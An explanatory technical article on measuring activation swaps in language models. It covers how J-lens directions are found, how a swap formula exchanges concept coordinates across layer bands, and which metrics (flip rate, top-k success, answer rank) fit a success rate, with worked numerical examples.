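# Measuring whether an activation swap changes a language model's answer: success rates, answer ranks and layer bands

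## What is an activation swap, and when does it count as a success?

In an activation swap, a researcher replaces one concept with another in a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The researcher then lets the computation continue and checks whether the answer changes to match the new concept. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. It grew out of activation patching, an older technique in which researchers replace an internal activation during a run and observe the effect on the output.

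Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top output is "8". The answer takes two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Questions with an unstated middle step like this are called two-hop prompts. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped spider for ant inside the model without changing the prompt, the top output became "6".

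Here, spider is the source concept and ant is the target concept. The original answer is "8", and the target answer is "6", which would be correct if the animal were an ant. The clean run is the same prompt run without any intervention.

A single changed answer can illustrate the effect of an activation swap. To report a success rate over a few hundred swaps, researchers must make decisions, such as what counts as a success, and the rate is hard to interpret without knowing those decisions.

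### How a prompt becomes a ranked list of answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, has 34 layers and represents each token with 2,560 numbers, according to *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a paper about a tool for viewing and editing these vectors.

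The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the layer's feed-forward network (the MLP) adds. Attention brings in information from other tokens, but only from earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. Both facts matter for swaps. Since layers add to the vector, a concept that a researcher writes in at layer 20 stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. And since attention only looks backwards, an edit can affect nothing except higher layers at the same token and at the tokens after it.

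After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

where z(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Softmax never changes the order, so sorting the vocabulary by logit or by probability gives the same list. An answer's position in that list is its answer rank, with 1 as the top. In the clean run of the web-spinning prompt, "8" has rank 1.

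### Why reading a concept is not enough

Researchers can look for "spider" in the residual stream without changing it, using a method that Gurnee and colleagues named the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each vocabulary token at each layer, the method finds a direction, called the J-lens vector, that on average across many contexts makes the model more likely to output that token. Comparing an activation with these vectors gives a ranked list of tokens. For the web-spinning prompt, "spider" appears in this list at the middle layers.

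"Spider" might be a by-product of a computation that happens elsewhere, rather than a step the model used to reach 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, compares such a by-product to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

Researchers had this worry before the J-lens, when they studied activations mostly with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, objected that a probe yields only a correlation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, designed a toy network whose output never depends on a particular piece of information, and showed that a probe could still read that information from the network.

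Real models have the same problem. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens finds *Texas* at the Dallas token and, from layer 23, also at the last token. Across 40 pairs of American examples, when they swapped the state for another at the city token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92 percent of cases. The same swap at the last token did so in at most 8 percent. A map of J-lens readings alone would not reveal this difference, because it would show *Texas* at both tokens.

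Whether a readable concept affects the model's output can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens picked up "Spanish" at about the same rate whatever they asked the model to do. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The experiment was small, with eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was close to total, and the J-lens readings would not have predicted it.

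### Four ways to change an activation

The oldest approach replaces a whole activation with one from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. The experimenter then checks how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have changed. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any change in the output comes from that difference.

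The idea developed between 2020 and 2022. Vig and colleagues borrowed it from causal mediation analysis, which medical researchers use to separate a drug's direct effect from its indirect effects, such as those of the aspirin patients take for a side effect. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", set chosen neurons to the values they would have had if the prompt had named a man, and measured how much the odds of "he" against "she" changed. Meng and colleagues added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one clean activation at a time to see which restored the answer. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points.

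Geiger and colleagues, whose name for the technique is interchange intervention, contributed the part that matters most for swaps: a prediction of the exact new output. Take a network that adds three numbers, and suppose that it first adds the opening two and stores the result somewhere. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, and paste in the stored activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 7 would show that the activation matters, but it would refute the hypothesis about what it holds. The spider experiment has the same form, with "6" in the role of 12. (*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical treatment, extends the method to variables that a network spreads over several of its components.)

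Copying a whole activation transfers everything the model had computed at that token, relevant or not. A swap in the narrower sense changes only the part of the activation that lies along two directions, here the J-lens vectors for spider and ant. It exchanges how much of each the activation contains and leaves the rest unchanged. This requires only the two words, not a second prompt.

Zahedi and colleagues tried both edits on a task where Gemma names a country's capital. Copying the country's whole vector produced the new capital in 99 percent of cases, and the narrower J-lens swap did so in 73 percent, which is why they treat the copy as a ceiling. Still, the swap moved the vector by only 1 to 5 percent of its length, and a random edit of the same size succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. A successful swap also ties the effect to two known directions, while a successful copy shows only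 that the effect lies somewhere in the vector's 2,560 numbers.

Steering adds a vector to the activation without removing anything. The vector can be a J-lens vector or the difference between two prompts' activations. Gurnee and colleagues injected "lightning" this way while telling the model in the prompt that someone might have implanted a thought, and the model reported lightning. On the legs question, steering towards "ant" would leave "spider" in place, so the two would compete.

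Ablation, by contrast, only removes information. The crudest version sets a whole activation to zero. Another replaces it with its average over a dataset, and a finer one removes only the component along one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a single activation on the Colosseum prompt carries many facts at once, including that the text is in English and that it states a location, so zeroing it can break the answer for reasons unrelated to the Colosseum. Even a careful ablation of "spider" tests only whether the answer "8" depends on it, not which answer should appear instead.

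### Losing the old answer and getting the right new one

A swap can have three effects on the output, which people often confuse. The original answer can stop being the top output, the target answer can move closer to the top, or the target answer can become the top output.

A swap can make the intended answer more likely, or remove the original answer, without making the model output the intended one. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that in the clean run "8" has a logit of 12 and "6" has a logit of 9. The model then gives "8" about 20 times the probability of "6", since exp(3) is roughly 20. A swap that only raises "6" to 11 cuts that ratio to 2.7, which is a large gain, but the model still outputs "8". Now suppose that the swap instead lowers "8" to 5 and leaves "6" at 9, and "4" comes out on top with a logit of 10. The original answer is gone, but the result gives no evidence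 that the model computed how many legs an ant has.

The flip rate is the share of trials in which the top output stops being the original answer, whatever replaces it. The swap success rate is the share in which the target answer becomes the top output. If the target answer gains on the original without becoming the top output, the answer rank or the logit difference between the two answers can show the change.

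On the Dallas prompt, a swap flipped the model's answer without succeeding. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped *Texas* for *California* at the last token, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "California", but the target was "Sacramento". The trial counts toward the flip rate but not the swap success rate. Counting it as a failure is more accurate, because the model output the new concept without looking up its capital. On the country task, failed swaps instead left the original answer unchanged.

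Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured the outcomes separately. They worked with concepts longer than one token, such as "black hole", and ran the removing half and the adding half of a swap on their own as well as together. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with directions they derived using the J-lens, as percentages of 2,400 trials:

| Intervention | Original answer still in top ten | Target answer in top ten | Target in top ten, original out |
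|---|---|---|---|
| Remove source and add target | 17.2 | 45.5 | 38.2 |
| Add target only | 38.7 | 39.6 | 22.2 |
| Remove source only | 33.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Add a random direction | 89.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Removal alone drove the original answer out of the top ten in two thirds of trials, which would make it a strong intervention if only lost answers were counted. But it brought the target answer into the top ten about as often as a random direction did. Adding alone promoted the target nearly as well as the full swap, but left the original answer in the top ten more than twice as often as the full swap did. Even the last column is more lenient than a swap success rate, because a target answer in ninth place counts.

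To support the claim that a model used "spider" to work out "8", a swap has to make the target answer, "6", the model's top answer. Removing "8" is not enough, because many kinds of damage can do that, but very few should produce "6".

### What a success rate depends on

Even with the outcome settled, the same model can yield very different percentages.

The choice of direction alone can decide the result. On the country task, Zahedi and colleagues got their 73 percent with J-lens vectors at layer 20, but only 2 percent at the same layer with directions taken straight from the unembedding matrix. Depth matters as much. Every swap at the country token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, by which point information about the country had already passed to later tokens. Zahedi and colleagues edited one layer at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues apply their swaps across a layer band, a run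 of consecutive layers, and at every token position. Position can make a large difference, as in the Dallas results, which were 92 percent at one token and at most 8 percent at another.

The result also depends on swap strength, the factor that multiplies the change. Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 trials in which they replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another. The target answer came first in 76 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. Strengths aren't directly comparable between papers, because doubling the strength in that experiment doubles both what the swap removes and what it adds, while the strength in Zahedi and colleagues' formula multiplies only what the swap adds.

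A single paper can use different cutoffs. In the 192 trials, Gurnee and colleagues count a swap as a success only if the target ranks first. In another experiment, the model picks an item from a category and the swap is meant to change that pick. There, they count a swap as a success if the target ranks in the top five.

Finally, the success rate depends on which trials are counted. Zahedi and colleagues keep only questions that Gemma answers correctly in the clean run, which left 25 of their 46 American cities. This filter is sensible because there is no point in redirecting an answer the model never had, but the resulting rate applies only to those 25 cities. The mix of concepts also affects the rate. In the 192 trials, countries swapped most reliably and number words poorly, so a set with more countries would have produced a higher overall rate from the same model.

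Knowing these choices makes it possible to compare studies meaningfully. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports the same kind of swap on Qwen, an open-weights model (anyone can download its parameters), with a success rate of 42 percent, compared with 40 percent in the original study. Both studies ran 192 trials and counted a swap as a success only if the model gave the target answer. The layer band, 24 to 48, is specific to Qwen.

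## How is a swap carried out across a band of layers?

To swap spider for ant, a researcher needs a direction for each word at every layer of the band and a formula that exchanges the two directions. The formula is simple at a single layer, but across a band, a second exchange can undo the first.

### Finding a direction for each word

A small change to the residual stream at layer l and token position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and later ones. For a small enough change, the relationship is linear, and a grid of numbers called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th number at layer l.

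The Jacobian for a single prompt depends on what that prompt happens to ask. On the web-spinning prompt, a push towards spider should raise "8", since the question is about legs. In most other texts, the same push would do more for "spider" and related words. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training data, and over positions within each prompt:

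J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The average includes later positions because a concept can influence words that come well after the token where the model holds it.

This gives one square matrix, J(l), per layer, with 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns for a model like Gemma-3-4B-it. Multiplying the unembedding by J(l) produces a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and the row for "spider" is the J-lens vector for spider at that layer. Apart from a normalisation step, the score of "spider" in the J-lens list is the inner product of this vector with an activation (the sum of the products of their matching entries).

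Researchers compute these derivatives by backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. Each backward pass yields one row of the Jacobian, so the full matrix takes thousands of passes per batch of text. A swap between two known words needs far fewer. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation that runs on a Mac, gets the J-lens vector for a single word from one backward pass that starts at the word's row in the unembedding. The lens also needs little text. Gurnee and colleagues found that it beat the older methods they compared it with after only 10 prompts, and the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper, describes a lens fitted on about 100 prompts as usable.

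Reproducing a published lens also requires matching some smaller choices. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last one sometimes adds noise. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for an open-weights model, does the same. It also leaves out the first four positions and the last position of each text, and averages within each text before averaging across texts, so that long texts don't count for more. With these settings, its code reproduced a published lens for a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost exactly. Over 12 concept words, its vectors and the published ones had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means an identical direction.

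### The exchange at one layer

Let v_s be the J-lens vector of the source concept and v_t that of the target concept. The swap has four steps:

1. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute c = V†h, where h is the activation and V† is the pseudoinverse of V. This gives two coordinates, c_s and c_t, chosen so that c_s·v_s + c_t·v_t comes as close to h as any mixture of the two vectors can.
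3. Exchange the two coordinates. The symbol σ(c) stands for the exchanged pair.
4. Write the change back: h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c), where α is the swap strength.

Everything in h that lies outside the plane of the two vectors stays as it was.

In a two-dimensional example, v_s = (1, 0) for spider, v_t = (0.6, 0.8) for ant, and h = (5, 2). The coordinates are c = (3.5, 2.5), since 3.5 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 2). Exchanging them gives (2.5, 3.5), and with α = 1 the new activation is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 2.8).

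*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, notes that the pseudoinverse is necessary because J-lens vectors can overlap. In the example, the inner products of h with the spider and ant vectors are 5 and 4.6. These overstate how much of each concept h contains, because they count the vectors' shared part twice. Exchanging the inner products instead of the coordinates would move h only to (4.84, 2.32), where spider would still score higher than ant, 4.84 to 4.76. Exchanging the coordinates swaps the scores exactly, giving 4.6 for spider and 5 for ant.

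The new activation also has the same length as the old one, √29 or about 5.39, because v_s and v_t are equally long, which makes the exchange a reflection in the line halfway between them. If v_t were twice as long, the same steps would give (5.45, 5.6), with a length of 7.81. The formula uses J-lens vectors at whatever length the averaging gives them, so one word can receive a harder push than another for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Multiplying both vectors by the same factor has no effect, since the coordinates shrink by as much as the vectors grow. *jacobian-lens* sums over the later positions where the written definition averages, but for texts of equal length the sum differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, so the swap is the same.

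The formula also has a shorter form. The exchange takes from one coordinate exactly what it gives to the other, so

h′ = h + α(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap therefore moves the activation in the direction from the source vector to the target vector, by a distance that depends on how much more strongly the source is present than the target. If the two concepts are equally present, the activation doesn't change, and if the source is barely present, it changes very little. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of their failed swaps involved source concepts that were weak in the J-lens before the intervention. They suggest that the model may handle such concepts, small numbers for instance, in some other way. That may be right, but the formula would produce part of the pattern anyway, because it makes the smallest edits when the source is weak.

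### What doubling the strength does

Call the difference between the coordinates d = c_s − c_t. The swap subtracts αd from c_s and adds αd to c_t, so the new difference is

d′ = d − 2αd = (1 − 2α)d

At α = 0.5, the two concepts' coordinates become equal. At α = 1, the difference d changes sign but keeps its size, which is the plain exchange. At α = 2, the difference becomes −3d, so the target's coordinate exceeds the source's by three times the source's original lead. In the example, the coordinates become (1.5, 4.5) and the activation becomes (4.2, 3.6).

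Double strength therefore overshoots a replacement, and it overshoots further when the target concept was absent to begin with. Spider and ant coordinates of (3.5, 0) become (0, 3.5) at normal strength and (−3.5, 7) at double strength. The activation then contains twice as much ant as it originally contained spider, plus a negative amount of spider, which pushes against that word. If the answer changes only at double strength, the ant direction can still redirect the model, but it took more than the original amount to do so.

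### Why repeating the swap can reverse it

The result of a swap at layer 20 is still in the residual stream at layer 21. Suppose that layer 21 adds nothing along the two vectors, and that the vectors barely change between the layers. If the researcher applies the same formula again, the coordinates (2.5, 3.5) are exchanged to give (3.5, 2.5). The activation returns to (5, 2), and spider is ahead again. Repeating the swap across an even number of layers would therefore leave no change.

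Whether this happens depends on what the layers add between swaps. If layer 21 adds two units of spider after the first swap, the coordinates become (4.5, 3.5), and a second exchange gives (3.5, 4.5), which is what the researcher wanted. The exchange goes wrong only when ant is still ahead when the next swap is applied. J-lens vectors also change direction from layer to layer. In the early part of the band, their average cosine similarity to the fixed directions of the unembedding rises from near zero to about 0.7 over roughly a fifth of the model's depth. Each new pair of vectors therefore captures only part of the previous swap's change.

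A researcher can avoid the reversal by taking the coordinates from the clean run. The researcher can either compute the change from these coordinates and add it at every layer, or exchange the clean values and overwrite the current coordinates with them at every layer. The table compares these two rules with repeated exchange of the current coordinates. It shows the difference d after each layer, assuming that d starts at 1, the vectors don't change and the layers add nothing along them.

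| Rule applied at every layer | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the current coordinates, α = 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exchange the current coordinates, α = 2 | −3 | 9 | −27 | 81 |
| Add the change computed from the clean run, α = 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| Set the coordinates to the exchanged clean values, α = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the last rule makes the same replacement at every layer. Adding the clean-run change never undoes the swap, but the additions accumulate, so two layers at normal strength have the same effect as one layer at double strength. A wider band would then also be a stronger intervention, and a comparison of bands would confuse the swap's location with its strength.

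### What "clamped" means

Fixing a coordinate at a chosen value goes by the name of clamping. In the notation above, it is

h′ = h + V(c* − V†h)

where c* holds the chosen coordinates. The term in brackets is the gap between the coordinates the researcher wants and the ones currently there, so a second application changes nothing. The researcher first runs the prompt without intervention and stores the coordinates at every layer and position, then runs it again and imposes c* throughout the band.

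Gurnee and colleagues describe this procedure only for some control experiments, in which they hold J-lens coordinates at their clean-run values at every position and layer so that a concept can't get back in by another route. In those experiments, c* is the clean pair. They also call several of their swaps "clamped", including the one that turned "8" into "6", but don't define the term. The natural reading is that c* is the clean pair exchanged, as in the last row of the table. But their swap formula uses the coordinates of h without indicating whether h comes from the clean run or the run already under intervention.

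The released code doesn't show which run supplies the coordinates for a swap. The documentation of *jacobian-lens* covers fitting a lens, applying it and displaying the results, but contains no swap. Among outside tools, *JLence* exchanges coordinates at layers 9 to 19 of its smaller models, with adjustable strength, and *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a web tool for open-weights models, exchanges them at whichever layers the user selects. The descriptions of both tools define the exchange but don't specify which run the coordinates come from.

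The published results suggest that Gurnee and colleagues used coordinates from the clean run. If they had exchanged the current coordinates at every layer with α = 2, the difference between the two coordinates would have tripled at each layer, growing by a factor of 59,049 over ten layers. The vectors change direction between layers, which would reduce that figure, but an edit anywhere near this size should wreck the output, whereas double strength made their swaps succeed more often. This is only an inference, so anyone repeating the experiment would do well to try more than one rule.

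Clean coordinates are also limited because they exist only for text that both runs share. This is not a problem when the experiment measures only the next token after a fixed prompt. But in another experiment the model completes a rhyming couplet, and swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changes "coming fight" to "morning light". From "morning" onwards, the clean run has different text at the same positions, so its coordinates no longer match the text in the swapped run.

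### A version that moves in one direction only

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a slightly different operation. They asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. They subtracted the activation's projection onto the soccer vector (the part that lies along it) and added a component of equal size along the rugby vector. The model then reported rugby.

This version does not move any existing rugby component over to soccer. If the vectors are perpendicular, a second application has no effect, because no soccer component is left to subtract. Some of it remains if the vectors overlap. In the two-dimensional example, the projection of h onto v_s is 5, and one application moves h from (5, 2) to (3, 6). A projection of 3 remains because v_t points partly along v_s. A second application gives (1.8, 8.4), and further ones approach (0, 12), which is more than twice as long as the original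 h. Repeated applications never move the activation back towards the source, but a swap across a band of layers can push it much further than a swap at a single layer.

On many trials, the one-way version and the exchange should give nearly the same result. For the sport experiment, Gurnee and colleagues chose targets that were not among the model's ten most likely outputs, so rugby's coordinate was probably close to zero. Exchanging a soccer coordinate of 3.5 with a rugby coordinate of zero is the same as moving 3.5 from soccer to rugby. The two operations differ when both concepts are present from the start, for instance when the prompt mentions both.

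### Which directions make the best swaps

The formula accepts any pair of directions, so researchers can use swap success to compare methods for finding them. Two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens, are natural comparisons for the J-lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, as if no layers remained. This is equivalent to replacing J(l) with the identity matrix, and it gives each word the same direction at every layer. The tuned lens uses a linear map and a constant offset for each layer, both trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction.

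Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate concepts at α = 1 in three sizes of Claude model, using directions from each of the three lenses. In all three models, J-lens swaps produced the target answer substantially more often than swaps with either of the other lenses. The rates for this comparison appear only in a chart, but the text gives J-lens rates of 54 to 70 percent for two-hop prompts. In an ablation test, removing the J-lens direction of an intermediate concept disturbed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

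Timing probably explains much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. *J-Space* applies both lenses to a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens list, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and leads from layer 22 to 24. In the logit-lens list, "spider" appears only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" at layer 29. This is one prompt on one model, but Gurnee and colleagues see the same thing on Claude. There, the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts in early parts of the band, where the logit lens shows what looks like noise. A swap has to act before later layers have used the concept, so a direction that becomes accurate only near the end is little use. Timing would also account for the wide gap between J-lens and unembedding directions on Gemma's country task.

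The tuned lens is trained to match the final answer, so it tends to show that answer early and skip the steps in between. On a two-hop prompt with the intermediate concept Mars and the answer "red", it shows "red" from the start of the band. The usual measure of a lens is how well it agrees with the model's next-token prediction. By that measure, the tuned lens is the best of the three at every depth, and the J-lens is the worst through most of the network. The lenses rank differently for swaps, which is a good reason not to choose swap directions by predictive accuracy. For example, a constant offset can improve a prediction without supplying any direction to swap along.

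Some of the J-lens's lead in the lens comparison could come from larger edits. The size of an edit depends on the coordinates, so a lens whose directions capture little of the activation makes smaller edits at the same α. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every edit to the same size in a different experiment, which compared parts of a concept's representation, but they describe no such step for the lens comparison. Rescaling might narrow the gap, but the ranking would probably stay the same, since a direction that captures little of the activation is also unlikely to be the one the model uses.

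### Concepts with several names, and names with several tokens

Covering a concept sometimes takes more than one word. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. They swapped these for "long" and "longer", and the model's Chinese answer changed from the character for "big" to the one for "long". In another experiment, they mapped every number from 40 to 49 to its counterpart between 60 and 69 at once. The same formula works for these swaps if V has a column for each word and σ exchanges the coordinates pair by pair.

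Names that span several tokens are harder to swap, because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. A concept such as photosynthesis shows up as the fragment "phot", which could also begin many other words. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens, but this did not help.

They therefore built a second tool, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear and never use it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. The average for a word w at layer l is μ_w(l), and the template is

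t_w(l) = (Σ(l) + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(l) − μ(l))

μ(l) is the average activation over all the passages, and subtracting it removes what every passage has in common. Σ(l) is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activation's numbers vary, individually and together. Adding the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot in general, leaving the direction that best separates contexts leading up to w from other contexts.

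Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, connects this template to an averaged Jacobian. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a smooth function, then the average gradient of g equals Σ⁻¹ times the average of g(x)(x − μ). Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that w comes next. The left side is roughly what the J-lens computes, and the right side is the template. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one activation, so Gurnee and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method, not as a proof.

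Templates go into the swap formula in the same way as J-lens vectors. One prompt describes Tchaikovsky only by his ballets and asks for his nationality, which Claude correctly gives as "Russian". When Gurnee and colleagues put Beethoven's template in place of Tchaikovsky's, the answer became "German", and the reverse swap works on a question about Beethoven. Neither swap works with the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names, "tch" and "beeth".

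Gurnee and colleagues then tested 112 swap pairs across the whole band, 53 with single-token concepts and 59 with longer ones. The J-lens succeeded much less often on the longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well on both. The template lens did slightly better than the J-lens on single-token concepts but slightly worse on a separate set of 50 two-hop prompts. With groups this small, the 95 percent margin of error on a success rate can reach about 13 percentage points, so the two methods are best treated as equal where both apply.

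Templates take more compute, a few hundred runs of the model per word, and the researcher has to choose the vocabulary in advance. They also make a successful swap harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues report that the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers. In the composer example, passages that lead up to the name Beethoven probably also share references to Bonn, symphonies and German titles, so a template averaged over them could encode "German" as well as the composer. Part of the new answer after a swap might then come from the template itself rather than from the model looking up Beethoven's nationality.

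## Which metric should measure success?

After a swap, the model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher has to reduce those logits to one number per trial. Whether the target answer ranks first is the most useful measure for testing a claim about what the model computed. The logit difference works better for finding where in the network a concept matters, or how close a failed swap came to succeeding. Either metric can mislead on its own, and the two can give different results for which of two swaps had the larger effect.

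The invented example below has a vocabulary of four tokens. It compares the logits from three ways of swapping spider for ant on the legs question. The top four rows hold the logits, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Clean run | Swap A | Swap B | Swap C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "8" | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Logit of "6" | 7 | 9.9 | 7 | 9.2 |
| Logit of "4" | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
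| Logit of "the" | 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Top output | "8" | "8" | "the" | "6" |
| Rank of "6" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of "6" | 0.6% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 38.2% |
| Log-probability of "6" | −5.07 | −0.98 | −1.29 | −0.96 |
| Logit difference, "6" minus "8" | −5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Normalised effect | 0 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 0.65 | 1.89 | 0.89 |

Only swap C makes the model answer "6", although swap A gives "6" almost the same probability. Swap B has the highest logit difference and normalised effect, but it makes the model answer "the".

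### Flip rate and top-k success

As a formula, the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[top output after the swap ≠ top output of the clean run]

N is the number of trials, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models arrive at stated confidence levels such as "highly likely", gives the same formula under the name "first token change rate". Swaps B and C count equally towards this rate. A change from "8" to "eight" would also count, although the answer is the same.

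The top-k success rate is the share of trials in which the target answer ranks k or better:

top-k success rate = (1/N) Σ 1[rank(target) ≤ k]

With k = 1, this metric is the swap success rate. With k = 2, all three swaps in the example count as successes, including the one that makes the model answer "the". With k = 4, even the clean run, which has no swap, counts as a success.

A lenient cutoff therefore needs a baseline. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces a model's stored representation of one image with that of another and counts how often the model gives the second image's answer. In one condition, the model often gave that answer without the swap, so the paper reports the difference from the no-swap rate on the same images. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem in their top-five test by choosing targets that were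 outside the model's ten most likely outputs before the swap.

The success rate also depends on which tokens the target has to beat. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) counts a success when the correct option has the highest logit of the four options in a multiple-choice question. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) ranks words against 1,500 fixed candidates. In 18 of 19 models, adding a word's J-lens vector about halfway through the network put that word first for 92 to 100 percent of 300 words. Against a full vocabulary, the rates could only be the same or lower, because the word would have many more competitors. In the four-token example, a researcher who compared only the numerals would count swap B as a success because "6" beats both "4" and "8", even though "the" ranks first overall.

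### Answer rank

As a formula, an answer's rank is

rank(w) = 1 + (number of tokens v with z(v) > z(w))

Tracking the target answer's rank captures changes that a top-1 count misses. If a swap lifts the target from 40,000th place to third, it fails the top-1 test, even though some part of the edit clearly shifted the model's output towards the target.

The drawback of rank is that it also depends on the other tokens' logits. In swap B, the logit of "6" is 7, the same as in the clean run, and "6" rises two places only because the logits of "8" and "4" fall below 7. In swap C, "6" has a lower logit than in swap A (9.2 instead of 9.9) but a better rank (1 instead of 2).

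Rank can also exaggerate small changes in logits far down the list and hide large ones near the top. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are implausible continuations with similar logits, so one of them might pass thousands of others by gaining a single logit. The few plausible tokens are further apart. A second-place token that trails the leader by 4 logits can gain 3.9 and still be second.

The mean rank is nearly useless because one very bad trial can dominate it. Suppose five swaps leave their targets at ranks 1, 1, 2, 3 and 20,000. The mean is about 4,001, which is not close to any of the five ranks. The median is 2. Averaging the logarithms of the ranks and converting back gives about 10, so the bad trial still counts without dominating the result. A plot of ranks also needs a logarithmic axis, because on a linear one the largest rank would squeeze the others together.

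Another option is the reciprocal rank, 1/rank, which runs from 1 for the top token down towards 0. Its mean over the five trials is 0.57. This measure gives almost all its weight to the top of the list, because falling from rank 1 to 2 lowers it by 0.5, while falling from rank 100 to 20,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. When Gurnee and colleagues injected 100 different concepts and asked the model what it detected, they plotted the median reciprocal rank against the strength of the injection, with a band for the middle half of the concepts. With an odd number of trials, the median reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the median rank, so it contains the same information as the median rank and is easier to plot.

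A median doesn't show how the rank changed in individual trials. For the test in which the model picks an item from a category, Gurnee and colleagues also plot each candidate's rank before the swap against its rank afterwards.

A report should also state whether ranks start at 0 or 1. Gurnee and colleagues count from 1, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda give a correct top answer a rank of 0. "Rank below 10" means the top ten if ranks start at 0, but the top nine if they start at 1. The logarithm and reciprocal of 0 are undefined, so if ranks start at 0, the researcher has to add 1 before computing either for a successful trial.

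### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

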